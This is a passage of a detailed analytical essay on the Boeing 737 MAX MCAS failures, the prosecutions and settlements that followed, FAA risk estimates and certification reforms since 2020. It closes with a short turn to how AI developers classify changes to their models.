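Forkner's defense was strong for the months before the simulator session, when even prosecutors said he did not know about the change, but it is weaker for the emails he sent afterwards. The verdict does not settle whether those emails misled the FAA, because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. A juror could believe that Forkner had kept something from the regulator and still doubt that he meant to cheat the airlines. The charge against Boeing was easier to prove in this respect, since it required only a conspiracy to obstruct a government agency's work by dishonest means.

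Boeing's admission does not settle the question either. The company negotiated the statement of facts with prosecutors, and Forkner was not a party to it. An account that confined the crime to two employees also suited Boeing. The Justice Department said it did not impose an independent monitor on the company partly because few employees were involved and senior management had not facilitated the deception. The House committee, which investigated a broader set of failures, put much of the blame on Boeing management's lack of transparency.

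### What Boeing paid in 2021

The Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed the settlement on the same day, 7 January 2021. It put the total cost to the company at $2,513.6 million:

| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding | $1,770 million | 70% |
| Compensation to the victims' families | $500 million | 20% |
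| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | 10% |

Boeing could subtract what it had already paid the airlines, so it owed less than the total in new money. The families' share averaged about $1.4 million for each of the 346 people killed.

The fine equaled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. This was the bottom of the range in the sentencing guidelines, which allowed up to twice as much. The department chose it even though it complained that Boeing had frustrated the investigation for the first six months.

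Prosecutors reached this settlement without consulting the victims' families. In February 2020 the department had told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologized for what it called a miscommunication. O'Connor ruled in 2023 that the department had violated the families' right to confer because of a legal error, not bad faith, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

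### How the case against Boeing ended

The Justice Department's official history of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that on 14 May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. This exposed the company to prosecution on the original charge, and in July it agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement on 5 December, objecting to its terms for choosing and supervising an independent monitor.

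He then set the case for trial, but on 29 May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, which covers fines, compensation for families and spending on its own safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025). *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's later ruling on the deal, describes the whole sum as fines. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The department could refile the charge if Boeing broke the agreement within two years.

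The department argued that Boeing had improved significantly since the plea deal and, Fortune reported, that taking the case to a jury would be risky. The second reason is not very convincing. Prosecutors had called the charge "readily provable" in their 2024 plea proposal, although this is standard language. Boeing pleaded not guilty at a hearing in January 2023, but in 2021 it had promised not to dispute the statement of facts at any trial and had accepted that those facts proved the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. But a Fort Worth jury had already acquitted Forkner on much the same evidence, and an admission in a settlement does not oblige jurors to convict.

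According to the department, the relatives of 110 victims either favored a settlement before trial or did not oppose this one. Other families asked O'Connor to refuse the dismissal. He granted it on 6 November 2025, but Insurance Journal reported that he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called the objecting families' arguments compelling but concluded that he could not block a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

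The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled against them. It held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so there was no longer anything to challenge. It found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 agreement in a video call two weeks before signing it. The court also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

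The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. The complaint about the result is fair, since no appeal court ever decided whether a judge could have set that agreement aside. Chiem (2026) reported in April, in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, that the families had asked all the judges of the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused in the latest reported ruling, which Curley (2026) covered on 26 May in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The dismissal stands, and no court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over MCAS.

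### How much deceit can explain

Deceit explains the final training decision well. The Aircraft Evaluation Group relied on Forkner's team for what it knew about MCAS. By Boeing's account, Forkner learned that his description was wrong and then repeated it to the group in writing, days after warning colleagues how admitting a difference could affect the training level. If he had corrected it, the group could at least have kept MCAS in its report, and pilots would have read about the system before flying with it.

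Even so, the deceit came after the group had provisionally chosen Level B in August 2016, when Forkner was apparently as mistaken about MCAS as the group was. His later silence may explain why the FAA did not reopen the decision, but the original mistake arose because nobody who knew about the redesign had told the people working on training. Forkner learned of the redesign by chance in a simulator, seven and a half months after the leaders of his own program had approved it.

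The theory explains much less about the engineering review. The technical pilots did not rate the severity of an MCAS failure, choose to rely on one sensor, or write the safety assessments. Boeing did not admit to deceiving the FAA engineers who received those assessments, and prosecutors counted the company's disclosures to airworthiness staff in its favor. Even if the jury had convicted Forkner, the verdict would not have explained why the assessments covered only high-speed flight.

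The courts gave the training decision more weight than the accident investigators did. In October 2022, O'Connor held that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately" harmed relatives of the dead, which made them crime victims under federal law. The Fifth Circuit went further and wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused the crashes. Unfamiliarity was probably one cause, but no crew would have had to deal with MCAS if the software had not acted on a single false reading.

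The argument about training also applies better to the first crash than to the second. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned about MCAS's low-speed range after the Lion Air crash, and by March 2019 every airline had instructions for stopping the nose-down trim. The Ethiopian crew still had no simulator training on MCAS, so the earlier training decision may have affected them too, but by then the FAA was no longer relying on Forkner's description.

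An honest email in November 2016 would have gone to the people who set pilot training requirements, who have no authority over how many sensors a system uses. They might have required simulator sessions, or asked the FAA's engineers why a function that supposedly worked only in extreme turns was now active just after takeoff. The engineers were still reviewing the stabilizer safety assessment that month, so they would have received the question before they delegated the assessment's approval to Boeing.

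## Whether a full review would have found the flaw

The rival explanations of the MCAS failure are all open to the objection that FAA engineers might have approved the 2016 redesign even if they had known about it and received an assessment of the complete system. In that case, classifying the change correctly would not have prevented either crash.

A review in 2016 would have fixed the flaw only if the FAA's engineers knew about the redesign, someone assessed MCAS as a whole, and the FAA's managers were willing to demand a safer design. In the months after the Lion Air crash, the FAA learned how MCAS worked, and it finished a full assessment in 2020, so how it acted in those years gives some indication of what it would have done in 2016.

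### What an issue paper could have shown

The FAA uses issue papers to formally review novel features. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

A full review would plausibly have found the flaw, because the hazard was not hard to work out. Repeated activations could move the stabilizer further each time, and an engineer who asked how far it could go would have found that MCAS had no overall limit. A catastrophic rating would then have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

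The rating is the doubtful step, because Boeing assumed that pilots would trim out each activation. The FAA acknowledged that uncommanded stabilizer movement had come up as a possible failure during certification, in written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after a December 2019 hearing. It also acknowledged that the expected crew response times "failed to take into account the full range of pilot experience". An issue paper might therefore have identified the danger but concluded that pilots would deal with it.

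### The safer version on the tanker

Boeing already knew how to make MCAS safer. Its version for the Air Force tanker used two sensors, activated only once and had limited authority, so it avoided the first three problems on the FAA's later list. An FAA specialist who compared the two aircraft would have had an obvious reason to ask Boeing why the MAX differed on each point.

The comparison shows that a safer design was feasible, but not that the FAA would have insisted on it. Using both sensors mainly required a software change, but pilots might then have needed a warning when MCAS shut itself off, and training in how to respond. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing left synthetic airspeed, a backup that calculates the aircraft's speed from other measurements, off the MAX partly because it might have led to more pilot training. Boeing would probably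 have resisted a demand that MCAS use both sensors for the same reason, though it would have been hard to defend relying on one sensor in an airliner when a military aircraft used two.

### What the FAA found when it examined the whole system

More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full time on recertifying the MAX, and the FAA left none of the findings on MCAS to Boeing. They spent over 60,000 hours on it, including about 50 hours of their own flight and simulator tests, and they analyzed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing. The table lists the seven hazards they addressed and the changes that dealt with them.

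| Hazard | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | MCAS uses both sensors and does not act on a false reading from one |
| MCAS activated again five seconds after a pilot released the trim switch | MCAS activates once, and cannot do so again until the angle of attack has dropped |
| Repeated movements could leave the elevator unable to raise the nose | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator control |
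| Crews could not manage the stabilizer and several alerts at once | Pilots have eight new or revised emergency procedures and more training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |
| A rare computer fault could move the stabilizer and required a quick response from the pilots | A new monitor detects false commands from the flight control computers and shuts them down |
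| A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's sensor, and nobody noticed | Repairs end with an independent check, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before it flew again |

The first change alone would have kept MCAS from activating on either accident flight. The next two protect the crew if it activates falsely for some other reason.

The computer fault is the most useful evidence for the value of a full review because it played no part in the crashes. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the fault emerged in Boeing's engineering simulator during certification tests that covered possible failures of the computer's processor and memory. The board, whose members had no role in the original certification, also made Boeing explain an error in its fault tree for a runaway stabilizer at low altitude. The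 accident reports could not have led reviewers straight to either problem.

Boeing had planned a much smaller fix. On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the new software might be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing first focused on when MCAS would activate and reset. The FAA then examined how MCAS worked within the whole speed trim system, which led to more extensive changes, and took two years to approve the result. This is strong evidence that reviewing a complete system finds hazards that reviewing only the altered part would miss.

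The review after the crashes is weaker evidence about 2016. By 2019 the FAA had two crashes to explain, foreign regulators were checking the same data, and a delivery schedule could no longer determine the outcome. No ordinary certification project gets 60,000 hours of review for one function. But the original flaw was much easier to find than the computer fault. A reviewer only had to ask what MCAS would do with a false reading, and a Boeing engineer had already asked that in 2016.

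### What the FAA did once it knew

The best evidence that a review would have had little value comes from the four months between the crashes. The FAA's quick risk assessment on 5 November 2018 led to its order on pilot procedures two days later. According to its written answers to Congress, the FAA had also concluded by then that the permanent fix was to change MCAS.

In a presentation on 17 December, Boeing told the FAA that its hazard assessment still described MCAS with the preliminary limits on its authority. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found in the presentation that Boeing had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but, citing "engineering judgment", had left it out of its analysis of single and multiple failures. Gates reports that in early January the FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in a series of meetings.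 The agency therefore knew about the redesign and had good reason to know that nobody had assessed it properly.

The MAX kept flying after the first crash, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second, which brought the fleet to 387. In February, FAA reviewers drafted a finding that Boeing had broken no rules.

The FAA's training staff were uneasy but did not stop the process. In January Boeing had proposed Level A training for the new software, which is meant for changes that remain safe even if a pilot never reads about them. On 1 March the chair of the FAA's training board replied that the software might not qualify, but agreed to evaluate the proposal and to hold simulator tests on 13 March, which turned out to be the day the FAA grounded the aircraft.

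Even after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA waited three days for evidence linking it to the first crash. It received more detailed flight-tracking data on 11 March and spent the next two days analyzing it. On 13 March, wreckage showed that the aircraft had been configured so that MCAS could activate. AVweb quotes the OIG's finding that officials had also been receiving information that pointed away from MCAS. The wait was defensible if the FAA needed proof of a common cause before grounding an aircraft, but that is a demanding standard when the agency already knew of an unsafe condition.

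Still, declining to ground a fleet is a different decision from approving a design. Grounding disrupts airlines and passengers immediately, and the FAA believed that its new procedure would keep crews safe until the software was ready. In 2016 no airline was flying the MAX, and the FAA could have asked for the same software changes at far lower cost. The FAA required a redesign in November 2018, which suggests that it considered the original unacceptable once it understood what a false reading could do, although it focused on the problem only after a crash.

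### How the FAA estimated the risk

The FAA's figures make its decision look worse. According to the National Academies, engineers first quickly judge whether a problem is urgent and then, if necessary, analyze it numerically using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Its inputs include the age and use of the fleet, how often the part fails and what has happened in past failures.

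The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure dates the MAX estimate to 3 December 2018. It took account of the new procedure but assumed that Boeing would leave MCAS as it was. The main inputs and results were:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and have a life of 30 years.
- One crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the other 99 would react successfully within 10 seconds.
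- Each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.
- There would be more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

The figure of 15 crashes, which became well known after the committee released the analysis in December 2019, assumes that 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years. The FAA chose to accept the risk only until July 2019, when it expected a fix. Over 30 years, the 4,800 aircraft would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, or about 9,600 for each crash. A fleet of 387 flying for the eight months to July would accumulate 258 aircraft-years, so the chance that another MAX would crash before the fix was ready was roughly 3 percent.

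An official could have seen this as tolerable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the recent world average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At four flights a day, those 387 aircraft would have made about 370,000 flights in eight months, so the ordinary risk of a fatal crash in that time would have been 12 to 15 percent. On the FAA's assumptions, MCAS raised that risk by only about a fifth.

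The whole calculation depends on how many crews would fail, so the next table changes only that number.

| Crews that fail to respond properly | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 74% |

The FAA had little basis for its choice. According to HSToday, the OIG found in 2023 that the agency had followed its normal process after the crashes but lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. By the time of the estimate, two crews had faced a false activation, both in the same Lion Air aircraft, and one had crashed. Neither crew had the new procedure, so the last row of the table is probably too pessimistic. But the Ethiopian crew did have it and also crashed, which had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening if the FAA's number was right.

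John Cox, a pilot who had flown earlier 737s, testified to the House committee that the speed trim system routinely moves the stabilizer without a command from the pilots. This is one reason crews might be slow to react, since a moving trim wheel is not in itself a sign that anything is wrong.

More than one engineer was involved in the estimate. FAA staff presented it to a review board in the Seattle area on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, and a Boeing safety engineer observed each time. The board presumably saw an early version at the first meeting. On 13 February the head of the FAA's Seattle certification office met Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX to sign a schedule for the fix.

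In its written answers, the FAA called TARAM one tool among several and said it "would never accept a risk of additional accidents without taking immediate action". It considered the November order to airlines to be that action. It did not tell the House committee which senior officials had known about the estimate. It also declined to discuss the estimate with a National Academies panel that Congress had asked to examine the method, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The panel still recommended a substantial overhaul.

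The episode was partly a failure of will, as it is usually described, but the FAA also overestimated how well pilots would respond, much as Boeing had. A reviewer in 2016 who believed that 99 crews in 100 would cope with a malfunction might have approved MCAS even knowing everything about it.

### The simulator tests during recertification

In December 2020, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Republican Roger Wicker, alleged that Boeing had improperly influenced an FAA test of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX. If the allegation is true, even a full review can fail to get reliable evidence about pilots.

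According to a whistleblower and former FAA safety inspector, two FAA pilots faced a runaway stabilizer caused by MCAS during a simulator test in July 2019. Just before the test, Boeing officials told them to "get right on that pickle switch", meaning the electric trim switch. A pilot from the FAA's certification office reacted in about four seconds, the time Boeing had assumed. The other, from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, took about 16 seconds despite the reminder.

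The whistleblower had also run informal trials with three crews in a simulator of the previous 737, which has no MCAS. All three crews recovered, taking seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabilizer and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it.

One FAA employee independently confirmed the official test and its results to the Senate staff. The staff then questioned another employee, who they believed was the slower pilot, but the Transportation Department's lawyers did not let the employee answer, citing the ongoing recertification work. The staff's account gives two dates for the test, July 2019 and more than a year after the second crash. July 2019 is more likely, because the whistleblower emailed the FAA in August 2019 about the informal trials.

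The Senate staff concluded that Boeing and FAA officials had decided the result in advance and appeared to be covering up important information. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because one of the two pilots tested took four times as long to react as Boeing had assumed, which contradicted the assumption the officials were supposedly trying to confirm. But if Boeing coached the pilots, the test was less able to show how they would react without help, which was its only purpose.

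The coaching allegation matters less for the aircraft that returned to service. The FAA eventually required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure after a stabilizer failure, so the final design would be acceptable even with the pilot who took 16 seconds. In 2016, the design still depended on quick reactions, so a coached test could have determined the outcome.

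### When managers reject a correct finding

The rudder cable dispute showed that FAA managers could overrule their own specialists on a known hazard. An earlier case on the Boeing 787 comes closer to testing the consequences of such a decision. Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer, described it in written answers to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. During certification, an FAA specialist proposed a steel containment structure for the 787's lithium-ion batteries, but management rejected the idea. Regulators grounded the 787 early in its service because the battery installation was unsafe, and the change that allowed it to fly again included a steel containment structure.

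Collins was a critic of FAA management and gave only one side of the story. But if his account is right, someone at the FAA knew the design and proposed the right remedy, and it made no difference. A specialist who asked for a second MCAS sensor in 2016 could have gotten the same response.

But the request for a steel enclosure was easier to refuse, because an enclosure adds weight and requires changing the hardware. MCAS needed new software, which Boeing was already rewriting.

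### Hindsight and the evidence still missing

Hindsight affects some of this evidence more than the rest. The members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review knew how both flights had ended when they judged what an issue paper would have revealed, and the decisive question is easy to identify after an accident. Hindsight also makes the FAA's response to the Lion Air crash look more reckless than it probably seemed at the time, when officials had one accident, a new procedure and a fix apparently only months away. Hindsight affects the evidence about the computer fault less, because that fault had not caused an accident.

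A review of the whole system in 2016 would more likely than not have changed MCAS. The hazard was easy to find, a better version already existed, and the fix would have cost little compared with the ones that FAA managers had refused to require. It is much less certain that just telling the right engineers about the redesign would have been enough. They would have shared everyone else's assumptions about pilots, and might have had no reason to calculate the effect of a second activation.

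Better evidence is possible. Researchers could give certification engineers an accurate but disguised description of the 2016 design, mixed in with descriptions of several harmless designs, and see how many ask for a second sensor. The FAA could publish how often its issue papers on flight controls have led to a design change, and how often it has closed them on the assumption that the crew would intervene. Testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with the original software and all the false alerts, would show how obvious the danger would have been to a reviewer who asked for a realistic trial. The most direct evidence about the FAA's willingness to act is probably in its internal messages about the December 2018 estimate. The House committee requested those messages but never received them.

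## Whether reform has moved the decision away from the manufacturer

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, its engineers decided that the safety assessment did not need revising, and no rule required anyone at the FAA to agree. Congress has since required the FAA to consider such a change for itself at several points. But the manufacturer still writes the first description of a change and proposes how serious its failures would be. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule, which Congress had told the FAA to revise, was still with an advisory committee.

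### What Congress required in 2020

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate every task in a company's approved manual unless safety or the public interest called for a limit. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. It repealed that instruction, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of US and European practice by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

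Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about an airliner's design. According to Elias, this includes the functions and failure modes of automated systems, any failure rated hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that software must correct for the aircraft to meet the rules. Boeing could hardly have argued that MCAS was exempt, whatever name it used, because the software existed to make the MAX's handling comply. Manufacturers must also update their disclosures as they learn more, so Boeing would probably have had to report both the wider speed range and the repeated activations.

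A company that fails to disclose faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million off each MAX if pilots needed simulator training, so the fine alone would not have outweighed the commercial reasons for disclosing little. The Act also allows penalties against individuals who knowingly make false statements, which may worry employees more than a fine on the company.

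The part of the Act most relevant to the decision of 30 March 2016 covers changes made during certification. According to an FAA notice on the provision, the agency must set several milestones at which it assesses whether a change has made a system novel or unusual. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to ask whether MCAS was still the modest addition that Boeing had first described. It could have answered well only if its engineers knew about the redesign, so the milestones depend on the manufacturer disclosing changes honestly, or on someone asking the test pilots.

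Congress also wanted each project to start with a single list of all new systems and intended changes known at the time. The text, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, explicitly lets the manufacturer make further changes later. That is sensible, since no company can finish a design before it applies for certification. But a list from January 2012 might not have included MCAS at all, and could not have included the version on the planes that crashed.

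### Delegates, pilots and training

Under the Act, the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots that a critical design feature relies on before it delegates findings on that feature. According to GAO, critical features include those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Had the Act applied to MCAS, the check would have come before the FAA delegated approval of the two safety assessments to Boeing. Boeing had rated a false activation as hazardous only in a wind-up turn. That rating should have been enough to trigger the check, but the FAA might then have examined pilots' reactions in that maneuver and not in an ordinary climb.

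A separate provision deals with the four-second assumption. Anyone applying to amend an airliner's certificate must show that the design allows for realistic pilot response times, using test data, analysis or another technical method, and in line with what human factors experts generally accept. The FAA must also include airline pilots with a range of experience in evaluations. Under this provision, Boeing would have had to defend the figure it took from old flight-test guidance, and its ten-second simulator result would have been hard to leave out. Of the Act's provisions, this one seems the most likely to have changed the design, because the severity rating and the reliance on one sensor both depended on how fast pilots would react.

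The Act also changed the rules for company employees who act for the FAA. Since January 2022 the agency has had to approve or reject each person a company nominates. The Act prohibits supervisors from harassing or threatening these delegates, or assigning them work that conflicts with their delegated role, and the company must tell the FAA about reports of such interference. The FAA must assign advisers to the delegates at large manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the manufacturer may stop them from talking to each other.

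These protections might have helped the engineer who worried about the single sensor and the repeated activations, because he would have had someone at the FAA to ask. But he seems to have accepted his colleagues' answers, and a right to speak to the regulator helps only delegates who think they have a concern to raise.

Other provisions correspond closely to events in the MAX program:

- Manufacturers may not offer buyers rebates tied to pilot training, as Boeing did with Southwest.
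- Pilots' manuals must describe automated flight control systems, so the FAA could not have agreed to remove MCAS.
- Appeals over technical findings end in a written decision, and FAA staff may not discuss a pending appeal privately with the company. This would have made it harder for managers to overrule their specialists quietly, as they did over the 787's lightning protection.

Congress required the FAA to assemble a team of specialists in engineering, human factors and pilot training for every application for a *new* airliner certificate. This requirement would not have covered the MAX, which had an amended certificate.

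### What the FAA has carried out

The FAA partly filled this gap itself. In February 2022 it announced wider use of technical advisory boards, which are panels of specialists from outside a project, like the one that examined the MAX before its return to service. GAO reports that the boards' tasks could include identifying features whose failure would be catastrophic, checking that project staff had reviewed all the major issues, and asking whether similar systems had caused trouble on other aircraft. A board with those tasks in 2016 would have had good reason to compare MCAS with the version on the Air Force tanker.

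The regulations have changed more slowly. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), which proposes adding the disclosure duty to them, was published more than three years after the Act. In August 2024 the FAA issued a final rule on system safety assessments, which standardized how manufacturers analyze failures in flight controls and other systems. Much of that rule concerns latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong, but the false sensor readings on the accident flights had immediate effects. A stricter method of analysis also does not help much if the manufacturer underestimates how severe the failure is, as Boeing did.

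The Act also created an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at manufacturers. It had 24 members, including representatives of unions, airlines and four companies with delegated powers, and at least 18 had to support any recommendation. In February 2024 the panel issued a report with 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. The panel thought Boeing had improved its delegated unit by reorganizing it to reduce interference, but found that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through their pay or layoff ranking. With so many industry members, the panel had no obvious motive to exaggerate this. The finding is also more specific than the earlier surveys on undue pressure, because it identifies how a company could punish a delegate without making a threat.

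The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations in February 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. In mid-2026 the OIG still listed two as open. One is for the FAA to set procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, including formal records of its approvals and flight tests. The delay is hard to excuse, because this group agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual after an exchange of emails. The other is to update the Changed Product Rule.

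### The unfinished rule on changes

Congress told the FAA to start revising that rule by the end of 2022. It wanted objective criteria for deciding when a change is significant, each change evaluated as part of the whole aircraft, and limits on approving novel or hazardous flight control systems under an amended certificate. It also asked the FAA to consider whether a certificate should eventually become too old to amend.

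In April 2024 the FAA set up an advisory committee on the Changed Product Rule. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the agency chooses members for their experience of applying the rule, an industry member co-chairs the committee, and the meetings are closed to the public. Manufacturers therefore have a large part in writing the definitions that will later govern their own changes. But they also know best where the present definitions fail, and the FAA can reject their advice.

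The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee sent its first report in December 2024. The FAA asked for clearer definitions in July 2025, and the committee responded with its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated 8 July. The addendum contains more than two dozen further recommendations, most of them about definitions and guidance.

The addendum describes a dispute over how to define a "product level change". The committee had first defined this as a change affecting an aircraft's key operational *and* design characteristics. A working group of aviation authorities from several countries objected that "and" should be "or". The group also thought the definition imprecise, and warned that it might lead to fewer changes being found significant. The committee agreed that it had not meant to require both, and replaced the definition with a simpler one.

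The new definitions would not have changed much for MCAS. The FAA had already found the MAX as a whole to be a significant change in 2012, four years before the redesign, so a better test of significance would have led to the same finding. A more relevant proposal is for a standard, repeated method for identifying the areas a change affects and checking that the list is complete. The angle-of-attack sensors escaped scrutiny because Boeing had not altered them. A check of this kind might have included them if it also covered the areas on which a change depends. All of this remains advice until the FAA proposes and adopts a rule.

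### What Boeing may sign

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from 1 June. Boeing has since regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly before the airline takes delivery. The FAA had taken over this task for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

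Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) said that the two had made comparable findings about production quality, and that Boeing could issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. Alternating weeks gave the FAA a better comparison than an ordinary audit because both were checking aircraft from the same production system, although Boeing knew it was being evaluated.

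*FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (Funk, 2026) describes the power that Boeing lost over the 787 as a right to "self-certify". An airworthiness certificate is a check on manufacturing, so regaining this power does not give Boeing control over approving its designs, though the phrase can suggest that it does. In 2018, an FAA inspector comparing a new MAX with its approved design would have found MCAS exactly as the FAA had certified it. The return of this power is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about who decides whether a design change needs review.

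The last two MAX models are a better test of the reform. The FAA approved the 737-7, the smallest MAX, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and human factors. This is a clear change from the original MAX's certification, although the statement doesn't specify how many findings Boeing's own unit made before the FAA looked at them. The agency also required new flight-control software, better crew alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

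The largest model, the 737-10, followed on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. But in December 2022 Congress had exempted both models from the Act's requirement for a modern crew-alerting system. It asked instead for narrower improvements, including an enhanced angle-of-attack system that deals with false readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Ryan reports that any 737 receiving its airworthiness certificate from October 2027 must have these improvements, and that airlines must add them to existing MAXs by October 2029.

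Shortly before the approval, the FAA also looked into a software problem that affected automatic navigation when a pilot abandons certain landings, and decided it was not a safety concern. The regulator, rather than Boeing, judged how much a software fault mattered during certification. But the FAA already knew about this problem, whereas its certification engineers in 2016 did not know that MCAS had changed.

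### How Europe divides the work

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies on manufacturers for such decisions at least as much as the FAA does. The FAA is responsible for compliance findings but typically delegates 90 percent or more of them, while in Europe the manufacturer is responsible for them from the start. The main differences GAO found are in how each regulator checks the company's work.

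| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs a delegated or company finding | One member of the company's delegated unit | The design engineer, then a verification engineer |
| Whether engineers may approve their own designs | Yes, though Boeing says its staff do not | No |
| Final check by the regulator | That the package is complete, with a closer look at high-risk areas | The technical basis of a sample of high-risk findings |
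| What the regulator audits | Certification work | Certification work and the design process behind it |

The difference in audits matters most for MCAS. GAO found that an American manufacturer largely determines what its design engineers share and how they decide what to share, "without verification by FAA". EASA's auditors can examine how a company reached a design decision. An auditor with European powers could have asked for Boeing's internal coordination sheets on MCAS, but might not have picked MCAS out of thousands of design decisions.

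In Europe, too, the manufacturer makes the first classification. It divides the project into groups of compliance work, assesses the risk of each and proposes how closely EASA should be involved, and EASA then decides. If a European manufacturer believed that a system like MCAS was a minor addition, its proposal would presumably reflect that.

GAO could not tell whether either system produces safer aircraft. Its account of European practice comes largely from EASA and Airbus, and GAO did not verify how the oversight works. EASA also approved the MAX, but that does not show which system is safer, because EASA acted as a validating authority, a role that relies heavily on the work of the regulator in the manufacturer's home country.

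### Whether a regulator could review everything

The FAA and the industry still defend delegation on practical grounds, chiefly that the agency lacks the resources to do all certification work itself. Elias points out that during a government shutdown, company delegates can keep working, while work that needs an FAA decision may have to wait.

The 2020 Act did not provide enough money to change this. It authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other specialists. If each cost $200,000 a year, the money would pay for about 135 people, or a tenth of the certification staff the FAA had when it examined its delegation system after the crashes.

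The FAA is also trying to reduce its workload. In June 2026 it proposed new standards for airliners and their engines that would cut the number of special conditions and exemptions. The Department of Transportation calls the proposal "both deregulatory and relieving". Writing familiar technology into the ordinary rules could free specialists to review unfamiliar systems. But a special condition is one of the few decisions the FAA may not delegate, so each one removed means one less time its own staff must look at a design. Whether the proposal helps will depend on how the FAA uses the time it saves.

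Critics of delegation reply that the shortage is partly a choice. EASA charges manufacturers fees that usually cover the whole cost of certification. Airbus put its fees at about €2 million ($2.3 million) a year for each project, less than 3 percent of the price of one MAX in Lion Air's 2011 order. American manufacturers could afford similar fees. The objection is that a regulator funded by them may come to see the companies as customers, which was already a complaint about the FAA.

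The critics' argument about the quality of oversight is stronger. The OIG concluded in 2021 that it was unclear whether the FAA could identify the next high-risk problem in Boeing's unit. More staff would help only if they learned about changes in time. Nobody can review every change, but deciding which ones deserve a review is much less work than doing the reviews. After the first test flights, a few specialists could have gone back to the MAX's flight-control plans and asked Boeing what had changed. This would have taken a small fraction of the time the FAA later spent on recertification.

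## How AI developers decide whether a changed model needs review

Boeing had to show a regulator that its aircraft met written standards, even though it chose much of what the regulator saw. The companies that build the most capable AI models have more freedom. They write their own rules on when a changed model needs a new review, apply those rules themselves, and revise them when they see fit. Laws in California and the European Union now require them to publish safety frameworks or report on their models, but the developer is still the first to classify a change.

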